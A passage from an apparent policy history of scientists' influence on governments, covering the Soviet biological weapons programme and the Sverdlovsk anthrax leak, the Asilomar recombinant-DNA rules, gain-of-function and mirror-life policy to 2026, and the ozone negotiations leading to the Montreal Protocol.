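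American intelligence had made the suspicion worse. From 1965, the FBI and the army fed the Soviet Union false information about American chemical and biological research. After Nixon's announcement, a double agent passed the Soviets the claim that a secret offensive programme was continuing. The White House learned of this only in early 1971, and the messages stopped by the middle of that year.

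Bangor Daily News' *Book details Soviet plans for germ warfare* (2012) reports that Leitenberg and Zilinskas, who wrote a history of the Soviet programme together, thought the deception might have led to a large increase in anthrax production. Leitenberg later concluded from his interviews that the deception had not affected the decision to violate the treaty. The Central Committee papers available to him don't mention it, but they date only from 1986 to 1992.

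The evidence for Ovchinnikov's influence is incomplete. The government has never released the documents behind the decision, and the defector who described his memorandum had heard about it only from friends. Former weapons scientists nearly all named Ovchinnikov as the most influential advocate, but they lacked clearance to see top-level decisions. Zilinskas treats the General Staff as the final judge of new weapons and thinks it was eager to copy any American technology.

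The Soviet Union would probably have kept some biological weapons without Ovchinnikov, since it had made them for decades. He more likely influenced the size of the new programme and its use of genetics. He may have done more than Meselson to change the scope of a state's decision, and he used his influence against restraint. Several colleagues said he had little personal interest in weapons and wanted money and power for his branch of science. His access to Brezhnev made him more dangerous than an ordinary weapons enthusiast, because a centralized state could carry out his advice with almost no public or political opposition.

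### Biopreparat

A secret order in 1971 gave military biotechnology high priority and led to Biopreparat, a supposedly civilian organization that the defence ministry controlled. It began work in 1974. The Soviet Union already had a large industry that grew microbes for medicines and food supplements, which gave the new institutes a believable cover. Another order, in 1974, promoted biotechnology in medicine, farming and industry, so Ovchinnikov's civilian colleagues also received the support they had wanted.

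Biopreparat was only part of the Soviet programme. Leitenberg counts 40 to 50 research, development and production sites, divided among Biopreparat and the ministries of defence, agriculture and health, plus a test site on an island in the Aral Sea. At least seven or eight plants were ready to begin production before a major war. Together they had the capacity to start making thousands of tons of biological agents within a year, but this figure is not an estimate of what was stockpiled.

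Staff numbers are less certain. According to a review quoted on Abbey's page for Leitenberg and Zilinskas's book *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program*, the program employed as many as 65,000 people from 1928 to 1992. That figure covers more than Biopreparat, and it is unclear whether it counts everyone who ever worked in the program or only the staff at its peak.

The weapons fell short of what Ovchinnikov had promised. By 1990 the Soviet Union had tested 13 agents with their delivery systems, but its stockpiles still contained only strains without engineered genes. Its bombers could spread these over Europe and China but could not reach the American mainland outside Alaska. Leitenberg found no evidence that the Soviet Union had the intercontinental missiles with biological warheads that some accounts describe.

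The Soviet government kept its biological weapons programme even more secret than its nuclear weapons because the programme was illegal. Very few civilian officials or military officers had clearance, so most Soviet scientists who might have objected did not know about the programme.

### The Sverdlovsk anthrax leak

In April 1979, people in southern Sverdlovsk, a city of 1.2 million in the Urals, began to die of anthrax. Compound 19, a military institute in the city, produced the bacteria for weapons. According to *Epidemiological indicators of accidental laboratory-origin outbreaks*, a survey of such accidents, workers had removed a clogged filter from an exhaust vent and not replaced it. The machines then ran for several hours without it. Scientific American's *Time to Worry about Anthrax Again* reports that the military did not tell even the local health authorities, who might have saved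 more patients if they had known the cause.

The Soviet government blamed contaminated meat for the Sverdlovsk anthrax outbreak. Meselson had been trying to investigate, and in 1986 Martin Kaplan, who ran the Pugwash conferences, helped him get an invitation to Moscow. *Discussions in Moscow Regarding Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak* (Meselson, 1986) records what four Soviet physicians told him. They said a factory had failed to sterilize a 29-ton batch of animal feed made from slaughterhouse waste. Private owners had fed it to their animals and sold the infected meat, which caused most of the 96 human cases and all 64 deaths. The physicians also said that autopsies had shown damage to the intestines but not to the inner surface of the lungs, and that no military personnel had fallen ill.

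American intelligence agencies believed that spores had escaped from Compound 19, but they could not prove it. Meselson had reason to be careful about their claims, because the Reagan administration had accused Soviet-backed forces in Southeast Asia of spreading a toxin called "yellow rain", and he and other scientists had shown that the samples were bee droppings. In 1988 he called the Soviet meat story "plausible", though he kept asking to visit the city. Outside scientists had trouble telling true accusations from false ones without inspections, and Meselson, a leading expert, gave some support to a false Soviet account.

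Meselson reached Sverdlovsk in June 1992, after the Soviet Union had collapsed, with a team that included his wife, the sociologist Jeanne Guillemin. Russian pathologists had kept evidence from their autopsies. *New Evidence on the 1979 Soviet Anthrax Epidemic* (Meselson 1993) reported their finding that the victims had inhaled the spores. The KGB had taken the hospital records, so the team reconstructed the outbreak from a government list of 68 dead, drawn up to compensate their families. They compared the list with gravestones, the pathologists' notes on 42 autopsies, and interviews with survivors and relatives.

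In *The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979* (1994), Meselson, Guillemin and colleagues mapped the probable daytime locations of 66 patients in the first week of April. Sixty were in a strip about four kilometres long, from Compound 19 to the southern edge of the city. Several victims who lived and worked elsewhere had attended military reserve classes inside the strip, beginning on Monday 2 April. Airport records showed that the wind blew along the strip for most of that day and hardly ever did again that month. Sheep and cattle had died in six villages farther along the same line, up to 50 kilometres away, and infected meat could not have produced this overall pattern.

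The team also estimated how much anthrax had escaped. At a ceramics workshop 2.8 kilometres downwind, about 2 per cent of the workers died. The calculation then had three steps:

1. The team assumed that 8,000 spores would kill half the people who inhaled them, and that people vary in susceptibility as much as laboratory monkeys do. On those assumptions, only nine spores would kill 2 per cent.
2. A model of how the wind disperses a cloud implied that a worker there would inhale roughly two of every billion spores released.
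3. Nine spores divided by that fraction gives a release of about four billion, which weigh a few milligrams.

Different assumptions about the lethal dose raised the estimate of the amount released by a factor of about 150, to nearly a gram. American intelligence had suggested about 10 kilograms. Wade noted that a release of less than a gram could have come from a large research experiment, and the convention permitted research. Officers at Compound 19 said they had been developing a better vaccine. The field study therefore established the source of the outbreak but could not show that the institute was violating the convention.

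The number of victims is also uncertain. Meselson and colleagues confirmed 66 deaths and thought the government's list might be nearly complete, but some witnesses put the toll at about 105.

### The defector and the admission of 1992

The first detailed proof of the wider programme came from Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of one of its main research institutes, who defected to Britain in 1989. By then the Soviet Union had been violating the treaty for 14 years. American and British leaders and their officials raised the programme with Mikhail Gorbachev and his foreign minister as many as 15 times between May 1990 and July 1991. Gorbachev repeatedly denied that it existed, although Politburo papers show that he knew it did.

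Gorbachev had let American seismologists monitor a nuclear test site. To explain his refusal in this case, Leitenberg points to Gorbachev's political weakness in 1990 and 1991 and to military officials who habitually lied to him. Gorbachev probably also received different advice on biological weapons. The physicist Yevgeny Velikhov had built a network that could challenge the nuclear weapons industry, but there is no sign of a similar group of biologists. Leitenberg says a small circle of senior Academy scientists helped keep the biological programme alive.

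In 1992 Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, admitted under American pressure that the offensive programme had existed and had continued until that March. In May Yeltsin, who had been the top party official in Sverdlovsk during the 1979 outbreak, said the KGB had admitted that military work caused it. In September Russia agreed to let American and British inspectors into its military laboratories, but its negotiators stalled and the talks ended in 1996. After Vladimir Putin became acting president in 1999, Russia again claimed that all the Soviet work had been defensive.

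In July 2001 the United States, under George W. Bush, also rejected a protocol that would have added inspections to the convention. The administration doubted that inspectors could detect cheating, and it wanted to protect American defensive research and companies' trade secrets.

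## Genetic engineering and pathogen research, 1974 to 2026

In July 1974 eleven American biologists asked scientists everywhere to stop certain genetic experiments because nobody knew whether they were safe. Scientists stopped, and two years later the U.S. National Institutes of Health (NIH), the government's main funder of biomedical research, issued rules that drew heavily on the biologists' advice. Meanwhile, the Soviet Union had secretly begun using the same methods to develop weapons. Scientists have since sought limits on experiments that make viruses more dangerous, on edited human embryos and on "mirror life", a kind of organism nobody has built yet. Governments have acted in all three cases, but not always because of the experts.

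### Recombinant DNA and the pause of 1974

In the early 1970s biologists learned to cut DNA with enzymes that recognize a short sequence and often leave matching loose ends. Fragments from different species can then stick together, and a second enzyme seals the join to make recombinant DNA. In 1973 Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer used this method to add genes to plasmids, small rings of DNA that bacteria copy along with their own chromosome, and put the plasmids into the bacterium *E. coli*. The bacteria copied the new genes every time they divided, so a laboratory could grow billions of copies of a gene from another species, such as a frog, overnight.

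Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, had planned to put DNA from a monkey virus into *E. coli*, but postponed the experiment after colleagues pointed out that the virus caused tumours in hamsters. Biologists knew *E. coli* better than almost any other organism, and the laboratory strain was harmless, but related strains live in the human gut. If the altered bacteria escaped, they might carry the virus's genes into people.

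Berg chaired the committee that wrote the 1974 letter, and Cohen and Boyer signed it. Berg, Baltimore and colleagues wanted the pause to last until someone had evaluated the hazards. According to Time's *DOOMSDAY*, the pause covered experiments with animal tumour viruses and those that would make bacteria more toxic or more resistant to drugs. The committee also called for an international conference and asked the NIH to write guidelines.

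Many scientists protested the 1974 pause, but all of them observed it, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*. The nearest precedent was in 1939, when Leo Szilard and a few other physicists asked colleagues not to publish work on nuclear fission that Germany could use, but a laboratory in Paris published anyway. The biologists had an easier task because few laboratories had mastered the technique, no war was approaching, and the conference gave everyone a date when the pause might end.

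### Asilomar and the NIH guidelines

The conference took place in February 1975 at Asilomar, on the California coast. The National Library of Medicine says 150 scientists attended, while Time says 134, and lawyers and journalists were also there. Some participants now thought restrictions were unnecessary, including James Watson, who had signed the letter. The lawyers warned that a laboratory could face lawsuits if its bacteria made someone ill.

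On the last day of the Asilomar conference, the scientists agreed almost unanimously to resume most experiments, with containment matched to the estimated risk. Physical containment, such as safety cabinets and filtered air, keeps the organism in the laboratory. Biological containment, which the biologist Sydney Brenner championed at the meeting, uses a host bacterium too weak to survive outside the laboratory. The participants also wanted to postpone a few experiments, such as copying genes from the most dangerous pathogens. In May 1975 an executive committee of the National Academy of Sciences approved the *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (1975).

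An NIH advisory committee, made up mostly of scientists, turned these principles into detailed guidelines, which the agency issued in June 1976. They set four levels of physical containment, from P1, an ordinary laboratory, to P4, a sealed facility with airlocks. They also set three levels of biological containment for *E. coli*. EK1 was the standard laboratory strain. For EK2, tests had to show that no more than one cell in 100 million could preserve the inserted DNA outside the laboratory. EK3 required further tests in animals and people.

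The committee assumed that DNA from humanity's closest relatives was the most likely to carry viruses that could infect people. It set these minimum levels for copying random fragments of DNA:

| Source of the DNA | Required containment |
|---|---|
| Harmless bacteria that already swap genes with *E. coli* | P1 and EK1 |
| Mammals other than primates | P3 and EK2 |
| Primates | P4 and EK2, or P3 and EK3 |

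A laboratory working with primate DNA could operate in a less secure building if it used a weaker bacterium. The containment levels were informed guesses, because nobody had yet measured the danger.

The NIH enforced the guidelines through its grants. Universities had to set up committees to check the work, and a researcher who broke the rules could lose funding. In 1980 Martin Cline of the University of California, Los Angeles, put recombinant genes into two patients, one in Israel and one in Italy, without his university's approval. The NIH punished him by withdrawing some of his grants, even though he had done the work abroad. But it had no such power over companies that took no federal money.

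NIH still works this way. In August 2026 it proposed replacing the guidelines with a policy that would cover all biohazards, including natural pathogens, and reduce paperwork for low-risk work. Under the draft in its *Request for Comment* (2026), an institution that accepts any NIH money would have to apply the rules to all its biomedical laboratory research, whoever pays for it. Public comment closed on 19 October.

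### Cambridge, Congress and the relaxation of the rules

The public joined the debate in 1976, when Harvard planned a P3 laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts. Two Harvard biologists, Ruth Hubbard and George Wald, opposed it, and Mayor Alfred Vellucci held televised hearings. In July the city council asked for a three-month halt to P3 and P4 experiments and set up a review board of local citizens. It later extended the halt.

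None of the board's members worked on recombinant DNA. The board heard evidence from both sides for several months and concluded in January 1977 that the research could go ahead under the NIH guidelines with some additions, such as further testing of the bacteria and a city biohazards committee. The council made these recommendations law in February. The ordinance covered everyone in Cambridge, so laypeople had extended the rules to companies, which the scientists and the NIH had left out.

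In 1977, members of Congress introduced more than a dozen bills to do something similar for the whole country. Senator Edward Kennedy wanted an independent commission with power over all recombinant DNA work, public or private. None of the bills passed, partly because legislators disagreed about whether federal rules should override stricter local ones such as those in Cambridge. Scientists also lobbied hard against the bills. The American Society for Microbiology coordinated much of the campaign, and biologists who had supported the guidelines warned that a law would be difficult to change as knowledge improved.

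New evidence helped them. At a workshop in Falmouth, Massachusetts, in June 1977, specialists in infectious disease concluded that nobody was likely to turn the laboratory strain of *E. coli* into an epidemic germ, even on purpose. The strain had lived in laboratories for more than fifty years and survived badly in the human gut. Some participants objected that its plasmids might still spread to hardier bacteria. That autumn Cohen reported that bacteria could make similar combinations of DNA without a biologist cutting and joining the DNA in a test tube, and Kennedy withdrew support for his own bill.

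The NIH began to relax the guidelines in December 1978. Its researchers had tested one of the original fears by putting DNA from a mouse tumour virus into *E. coli* and giving the bacteria to mice. The mice did not become infected in the most realistic tests, and no laboratory had reported an illness from recombinant DNA. By the early 1980s most experiments needed only basic precautions.

The scientists had changed their causal beliefs in response to evidence, as Peter Haas expected an epistemic community to do. They also had careers, and in some cases companies, that would benefit from looser rules. The mouse experiments and the safety record since then suggest they were right about most laboratory work, whatever their motives.

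The biologists restrained themselves and used the government's money to make sure that others did too, but they did not restrain a state that wanted to do something dangerous. The American government had no programme it was reluctant to give up, and the scientists themselves bore most of the burden of the delay. Their influence was still large by the counterfactual test, since the NIH would hardly have written such rules in 1976 without their letter.

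### What Asilomar left out

Kennedy complained in 1975 that scientists had made public policy in private. They had decided among themselves to begin and end the pause, and the public had no vote at Asilomar. The organizers also kept biological weapons and the genetic alteration of people off the agenda. Historians such as Susan Wright and Sheldon Krimsky, a former member of the Cambridge review board, argued that this narrowed the question from whether society wanted the technology to how laboratories could contain it.

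Commerce was missing too. Stanford and the University of California applied for a patent on Cohen and Boyer's method in November 1974, during the pause. Boyer helped found the biotechnology company Genentech in April 1976, two months before the NIH issued its guidelines, which did not bind the company.

Berg and other organizers replied that they had less than four days and needed an agreement. Scientists could estimate whether a bacterium would survive in a sewer, but had no special authority on the ethics of altering people. Arguments about weapons or patents might have prevented an agreement and left laboratories with no rules once the pause broke down. The public also gained a say in 1978, when the government reserved about a third of the seats on the NIH advisory committee for people representing public interests.

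This reply is convincing about the Asilomar conference, because the narrow agenda made agreement possible. It is less convincing about weapons. The Asilomar rules limited accidents by researchers who wanted to avoid them, but laboratory containment would not have stopped a government that wanted germs to spread, and the Biological Weapons Convention had no inspectors.

### Research that makes viruses more dangerous

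In 2011 two laboratories, in the Netherlands and Wisconsin, announced that they had altered H5N1 bird flu so that it could spread through the air between ferrets, the usual stand-in for humans in flu research. They wanted to learn which mutations to look for in nature. Critics feared that the altered virus would escape or that someone would copy it. Flu researchers voluntarily stopped this work in January 2012 and resumed it a year later, as the U.S. government prepared the new rules that Yandell describes in *Regulating Dangerous Research*.

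Gain-of-function research gives an organism new abilities. In July 2014 several hundred scientists, with the epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch among the organizers, called for a halt to experiments that could create pandemic viruses. Another group defended the work as safe and necessary. That summer government laboratories had a series of accidents, one of which may have exposed dozens of workers to live anthrax. In October the Obama administration stopped funding gain-of-function research on influenza and on the coronaviruses that cause SARS and MERS.

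The pause halted 21 projects, about half of which the NIH later allowed to resume. It ended in December 2017, when the government introduced a special review for experiments likely to create a potential pandemic pathogen. Lipsitch's group probably influenced which experiments the government stopped, but the accidents better explain the timing of the pause, since critics had been making much the same argument since 2011. Because the experts were divided, officials could choose a temporary halt followed by case-by-case review, which gave each side part of what it wanted.

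The Covid-19 pandemic turned a dispute among specialists into a partisan one. People disagree about whether the virus came from a laboratory in Wuhan that had received American money or spread from animals. New federal rules in May 2024 extended special review to more experiments but were narrower than a draft that had alarmed many scientists, according to the University of Nebraska Medical Center's *White House overhauls rules for risky pathogen studies* (2024). Lipsitch gave the rules an A minus in an interview with Zimmer and Mueller (2024).

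Those rules were due to take effect on 6 May 2025. On 5 May President Donald Trump signed an executive order that told agencies to stop funding "dangerous gain-of-function research" and to replace the 2024 policy. In *President Donald J. Trump Achieves Improved Safety and Security of Biological Research* (2025), the White House accused researchers of using "subjective interpretation" to evade oversight. Huxiu reported in *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026) that the NIH soon suspended 40 projects, about half of them on tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable.

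The order gave officials 120 days to write the new policy, and they took more than a year. The U.S. government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) bears the date 20 July 2026. It bans federal funding for an experiment that meets two conditions:

- The experiment aims at, achieves or has a substantial risk of achieving one of seven outcomes, such as making a biological agent spread more easily, resist treatment or infect new hosts, or bringing back an extinct one.
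- The result could seriously harm society, for example by overwhelming hospitals or damaging agriculture.

Scientists must state in writing whether their proposals meet this definition. If an experiment might meet it, an independent government board reviews the experiment before an agency can fund it. Violators can lose their current grants and become ineligible for new ones for up to five years. The policy also bars federal funding for life sciences research in "countries of concern", which Huxiu says include China. It does not ban privately funded experiments, and banning them would require further action. Nor does it ban purely computational research unless a foreign entity of concern is involved.

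The policy gave agencies two different deadlines for issuing detailed guidance, mid-November in one passage and mid-January 2027 in another. The 2025 suspension remains in force until the guidance and the review system are in place.

Even supporters of tighter control have doubts about the policy. Lipsitch thought officials could apply it in ways ranging from "too permissive to too restrictive", according to SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*. The microbiologists' society told CIDRAP that the country should invest in safer laboratories and training rather than risk banning useful research (*Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*).

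The main difference from 1976, when the NIH and its scientific advisers wrote the first guidelines, is that the White House set the 2026 policy and kept the final say over how each agency applies it. Lipsitch and his allies had spent more than a decade explaining why some experiments were too dangerous, and the administration used their argument. But these experts supplied reasons for the ban more than they caused it. The administration also had political motives, including anger over Covid-19 and distrust of the agencies that had funded work in Wuhan, and it went further than many of them advised.

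### The gene-edited babies in China

He Jiankui, a biophysicist at the Southern University of Science and Technology in Shenzhen, announced in November 2018 that he had helped create the first babies with edited genomes. He had used CRISPR, a method for cutting DNA at a chosen point, to alter the CCR5 gene in embryos that became twin girls. Some people who inherit a particular damaged form of this gene resist HIV, and the twins' father had the virus. But doctors already had safe ways to prevent infection in such cases. The edits did not match the naturally occurring damaged form, and the girls could pass them on to their children.

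Experts had already advised against heritable genome editing. In 2015 UNESCO's bioethics committee said doctors should edit the human genome only "without enacting modifications for descendants", as UN News (2015) reported. An international summit that year, which the Chinese Academy of Sciences helped to organize, called it irresponsible to proceed before scientists had resolved the safety questions and society broadly agreed. Chinese guidelines from 2003 prohibited implanting embryos altered for research but set no criminal penalty.

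Professional disapproval did not stop He Jiankui. Several American scientists heard about his plan beforehand, and some urged him to drop it, but none made it public. The 1974 pause had worked because biologists could expect their colleagues to notice and condemn a violation. But his project needed only a small team, a willing clinic and secrecy until the babies were born.

More than 120 Chinese scientists condemned He Jiankui's experiment in an open letter on the day the news broke. They called on regulators to act quickly and said he had badly damaged the reputation of Chinese science. Within days the Ministry of Science and Technology ordered his work to stop. In December 2019 a Shenzhen court convicted him of practising medicine illegally, sentenced him to three years in prison and fined him 3 million yuan. Two colleagues received lighter sentences. The court also confirmed that a third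 gene-edited baby had been born.

China then changed its laws. Its civil code, in force since January 2021, requires research on human genes and embryos to respect health and ethics. Since March 2021 it has been a crime to implant an edited or cloned human embryo, with a sentence of up to seven years in serious cases. Guidelines in 2024 ruled out clinical use of edits that children could inherit, and since May 2026 a State Council regulation has put clinical research on new biomedical techniques under closer national control. In the United States, Congress has used spending laws since 2015 to stop regulators from considering any trial that would begin a pregnancy with an edited embryo.

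The Chinese government could act quickly partly because it had little to give up. It had no known programme to edit babies, and the scandal was embarrassing it abroad. The scientists' protest letter showed that the profession would support punishment, and specialists helped to draft the later rules. But worldwide outrage would probably have led to a prosecution without the letter. Experts had more influence on the content of the rules than on the decision to punish He Jiankui.

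### The warning against mirror life

Many biological molecules can exist in two forms that mirror each other, like a left and a right hand. Life on Earth builds its proteins almost entirely from left-handed amino acids and its DNA from right-handed sugars. A mirror bacterium would be built from the opposite forms. Immune systems recognize germs largely by the shape of their molecules, so they might fail to stop it, and the viruses and microbes that normally kill bacteria might be unable to attack it.

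Mirror bacteria might endanger people even though their enzymes would have the wrong shape to digest ordinary food easily, according to BBC Science Focus' *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'* (2026). *E. coli* can live on some nutrients that have no left or right form, and other bacteria need little more than simple chemicals such as carbon dioxide, so mirror versions of either could find enough to eat.

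In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in *Science* that nobody should create a mirror organism without strong evidence that it would be safe. They published while the danger was still remote. Chemists have made mirror enzymes that copy mirror DNA, but nobody has made a mirror version of the ribosome, which builds a cell's proteins and itself contains more than 50 of them. Glickstein (2026), in *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life*, estimates that mirror life is perhaps 10 to 30 years away.

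According to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), several leading scientists who once tried to create mirror bacteria now agree that nobody should. Like Berg, they gave up their own work, but the Asilomar scientists wanted to resume theirs under containment. Kalra, Crawford and colleagues (2026) argue in *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life* that the first successful mirror-life experiment might make containment impossible. They recommend that the United States promise not to develop mirror life, even if it suspects another country of doing so, and that it work openly with China. President Nixon made a similar choice in 1969, when he gave up biological weapons without waiting for the Soviet Union to do the same.

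Not every specialist accepts the danger of mirror life. David Perrin, a biochemist at the University of British Columbia, told BBC Science Focus that short mirror proteins have provoked strong immune responses in some animal studies. He also said that several common antibiotics should work on mirror cells and that chemists could make mirror versions of others. In a survey of professionals reported in the University of Kent's *A New Social Compact to Grapple with ‘Mirror Life’*, 80 per cent said governments should already be considering regulation. Only 27 per cent wanted an immediate ban on research aimed at creating mirror organisms, while 31 per cent were opposed and 42 per cent were unsure.

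Supporters of a limit also disagree about where to set it. Mirror molecules could be used in longer-lasting medicines, and a mirror ribosome would make those molecules easier to produce, but it would also remove one of the main obstacles to making a mirror cell. Some researchers would allow the ribosome and ban only later steps. Others want to stop earlier, so that breaking one rule would not be enough to create a mirror cell.

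No government had passed a law against mirror-life research by September 2026, according to Huxiu. But the American policy of July 2026 denies it federal money, in a footnote that lists the "creation of mirror organisms" as a way of making a biological agent more harmful. The United Nations Secretary-General's scientific advisers have warned of a possible catastrophe. A working group is preparing recommendations for governments, according to the Carnegie Endowment's *Mirror Life Policy Working Group* page. Its four chairs include the president of the European Research Council and the head of a Chinese Academy of Sciences institute.

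The footnote is better evidence of expert influence than the rest of the American policy. Officials would have had little reason to mention mirror organisms without the scientists' warning, since voters were not demanding a ban. Still, the government gave up almost nothing by banning them, because nobody was known to be trying to build one by 2026 and most experts saw little use for one.

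## Chemicals that deplete the ozone layer, 1974 to 2026

In 1974 two chemists calculated that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases used in spray cans and refrigerators, would slowly destroy the ozone that shields the earth from ultraviolet light. In 1987, 24 countries and the European Community agreed in Montreal to halve their use of CFCs, and governments later agreed to stop making them for almost all purposes. The ozone scientists got more of what they asked for than the physicists who opposed the hydrogen bomb or nuclear testing. But governments had much less to lose by giving up CFCs than by giving up a weapon, and the largest manufacturer came to support the limit, so scholars disagree about how much credit the scientists deserve.

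### How CFCs destroy ozone

CFCs are compounds of carbon, chlorine and fluorine. Manufacturers began to use them around 1930 because they do not burn, are not poisonous and react with almost nothing. For the same reason they survive in the lower atmosphere and drift up over several years into the stratosphere, where most ozone lies. Ultraviolet light there splits off chlorine atoms, which attack ozone (O₃) in two steps:

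- Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂
- ClO + O → Cl + O₂

The chlorine atom comes out of the second reaction unchanged, so one atom can destroy many thousands of ozone molecules before it ends up in a more stable compound. With less ozone overhead, more ultraviolet light reaches the ground, where it causes skin cancer and cataracts and damages crops.

Ozone loss is greatest over Antarctica. NOAA, the American government's ocean and weather agency, explains that a ring of winds called the polar vortex traps very cold air there, and clouds form in the stratosphere (NOAA, 2026). Chemical reactions on the cloud particles turn stable chlorine compounds into forms that sunlight can break apart in spring. Nobody had predicted this when the debate over CFCs began.

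### From spray cans to the Vienna Convention

Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, of the University of California, Irvine, published a paper in *Nature* in June 1974 predicting that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) would deplete the ozone layer. They based the prediction on laboratory chemistry and other people's measurements, and had not observed any loss of ozone. Manufacturers called the idea unproven, but DuPont, the largest of them, promised in newspaper advertisements to stop producing CFCs if reputable evidence showed a hazard to health.

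American shoppers began to give up spray cans before the government acted. In 1976 the National Academy of Sciences supported the hypothesis and estimated that continued CFC emissions would eventually destroy about 7 per cent of the ozone layer. Two years later the United States banned CFCs in nearly all spray cans, which had accounted for about half of American use. Canada, Sweden and Norway adopted similar bans. Manufacturers could switch to other propellants or to pumps at little cost. The European Community cut its use in spray cans by only 30 per cent and capped production capacity well above what its factories were making.

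Pielke's *More Problems With the FJC Science Manual for Federal Judges* disputes the popular account that governments acted on ozone because the science was beyond question. The aerosol ban supports him, since the American government imposed it years before anyone detected a serious loss of ozone. The Academy's forecasts of the eventual loss were also unstable, rising to about 16 per cent in 1979 and then falling to between 2 and 4 per cent by 1984. As the estimates fell, the Reagan administration dropped plans for further rules and DuPont stopped most of its research on substitutes.

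In March 1985 governments adopted the Vienna Convention for the Protection of the Ozone Layer, which committed them to do research and exchange information but did not limit CFCs. The United States, Canada and the Nordic countries had wanted every country to ban CFC spray cans, while the European Community had wanted every country to cap its CFC production capacity. Each side had already adopted the measure it proposed. The delegates agreed to resume talks on a binding protocol, with 1987 as the target.

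### What the negotiators knew in 1987

Two months after the Vienna meeting, Joseph Farman and two colleagues at the British Antarctic Survey reported that ozone over their station each October had fallen by roughly a third since the 1960s. NASA scientists then found in satellite data that the "hole" extended across the whole continent. No model had forecast it, and researchers disagreed about the cause. Some blamed chlorine, and others suspected changes in the winds or the solar cycle.

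In January 1986 NASA, the World Meteorological Organization (WMO) and several other agencies published an assessment by about 150 scientists. It projected that if CFC emissions stayed at their 1980 rate, the world would lose about 9 per cent of its ozone in the second half of the twenty-first century. CFC sales were by then growing again, so the loss could be larger. That autumn an American expedition to Antarctica found unusual chlorine compounds in the ozone hole, which suggested that CFCs were the cause but did not prove it.

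Because the cause of the Antarctic hole was still in doubt, the negotiators agreed to leave the hole out of their formal deliberations and rely on the global forecasts. On 16 September 1987 they signed the Montreal Protocol. It required industrial countries to freeze their use of five CFCs at the 1986 level from mid-1989, then cut it to 20 per cent below that level from 1993 and 50 per cent below it from 1998. It also required them to freeze their use of three halons, related gases used in fire extinguishers.

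Governments signed the first limit based on forecasts and an unexplained observation, and they used the decisive evidence that came later to tighten it. During August and September 1987, a NASA aircraft flew into the hole from southern Chile and measured chlorine monoxide, the ClO in the reactions above. Ozone was scarce where chlorine monoxide was abundant. The researchers announced their first results two weeks after the signing. In March 1988, a panel of more than 100 scientists concluded that CFCs were the main cause of the hole and that ozone had also declined over the populated northern latitudes.

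### Haas's experts inside government

Peter Haas made this case one of the main examples of his theory of epistemic communities. *Banning chlorofluorocarbons* (Haas, 1992) describes a transnational community of atmospheric scientists and sympathetic officials who gathered the evidence and passed it to governments and manufacturers. Their methods ranged from persuading individuals to taking control of decision-making channels. Haas credited them with affecting the timing and strictness of the rules.

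The community had members in the U.S. Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), the State Department and NASA. Mostafa Tolba, an Egyptian microbiologist, directed the UN Environment Programme, which ran the negotiations. In April 1987 his agency brought atmospheric modellers together in Würzburg, Germany, to compare their forecasts, and the results strengthened the case for controlling more than the two most common CFCs. Tolba also met privately with the heads of the main delegations and pressed them for real cuts.

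Richard Benedick, a deputy assistant secretary of state, led the American delegation. In November 1986 he and his allies at the EPA won approval for a position calling for a freeze followed by cuts of up to 95 per cent. According to Haas, the community's influence over the United States and DuPont changed the conditions under which other governments and companies had to decide.

Haas defined this community broadly. *The epistemic community for the protection of the ozone layer*, a chart based on his study, lists Benedick and another State Department official alongside Molina, Rowland and Farman. Benedick was a career diplomat with training in economics. If the community includes the official who negotiated the treaty, it had access to the negotiations by definition. The evidence for scientists' influence is stronger where they persuaded people outside the community.

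### The attempt to reverse the American position

By early 1987 other parts of the Reagan administration had noticed how far Benedick's instructions went. Interior Secretary Donald Hodel, White House science adviser William Graham and budget office staff complained that senior officials had never properly reviewed them. They questioned the science and the cost, and doubted that other countries would comply. A cabinet committee, the Domestic Policy Council, reopened the question while the talks were under way.

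On 29 May newspapers reported that Hodel had suggested "personal protection" as an alternative to a treaty, meaning hats, sunglasses and sunscreen. Hodel said the reports distorted his view, but environmentalists came to a press conference in hats and dark glasses, and cartoonists mocked the idea. A week later the Senate voted 80 to 2 for a resolution urging Reagan to keep the original position. The president's Council of Economic Advisers had found that the value of preventing skin cancer deaths far exceeded the cost of controls. Secretary of State George Shultz and the EPA's administrator, Lee Thomas, backed Benedick, and in June Reagan sided with them.

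A lawsuit also weakened the opponents. The Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group that was also monitoring Soviet test sites at the time, had sued the EPA for failing to regulate CFCs after the aerosol ban. A court-approved settlement required the agency to make a final decision by November 1987. American manufacturers could therefore face regulation at home even without a treaty, and they preferred a treaty that would also bind their European competitors.

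The experts' supporters could therefore also make their case in Congress, the courts and the press. Truman could silence his advisers on the hydrogen bomb because their evidence was secret. Almost everything about ozone was public, so exposure hurt the officials trying to change the policy in private. The scientists and their allies had put the deep cuts on the agenda, but they needed economists, senators and two members of the cabinet to keep the cuts there.

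### Litfin on framing and Parson on assessment

*Ozone discourses* (Litfin, 1994) rejects the idea that agreement among scientists produced the treaty. It gives more weight to "knowledge brokers", the people who select research findings and translate them for policymakers. Many worked at middle levels of the EPA and NASA. The Americans and Europeans had access to much the same science in 1986, but European officials concluded from it that there was time to wait.

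In her account the brokers changed the question. Atmospheric models disagreed about how much ozone would disappear by a given year, so EPA analysts asked what it would take to stop chlorine from building up. That calculation is much simpler. In the mid-1980s the atmosphere held roughly 8 million tonnes of CFC-12, the most common CFC, and about 1 per cent of it broke down each year:

8,000,000 tonnes × 0.01 = 80,000 tonnes removed a year

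The world was releasing about 400,000 tonnes a year, so the concentration would keep rising until emissions fell by about 80 per cent. The EPA estimated that the main CFCs needed a cut of around 85 per cent. Put this way, a freeze looked like a decision to let the danger grow, and so did the 50 per cent cut that governments accepted in Montreal as a compromise between the American and European positions.

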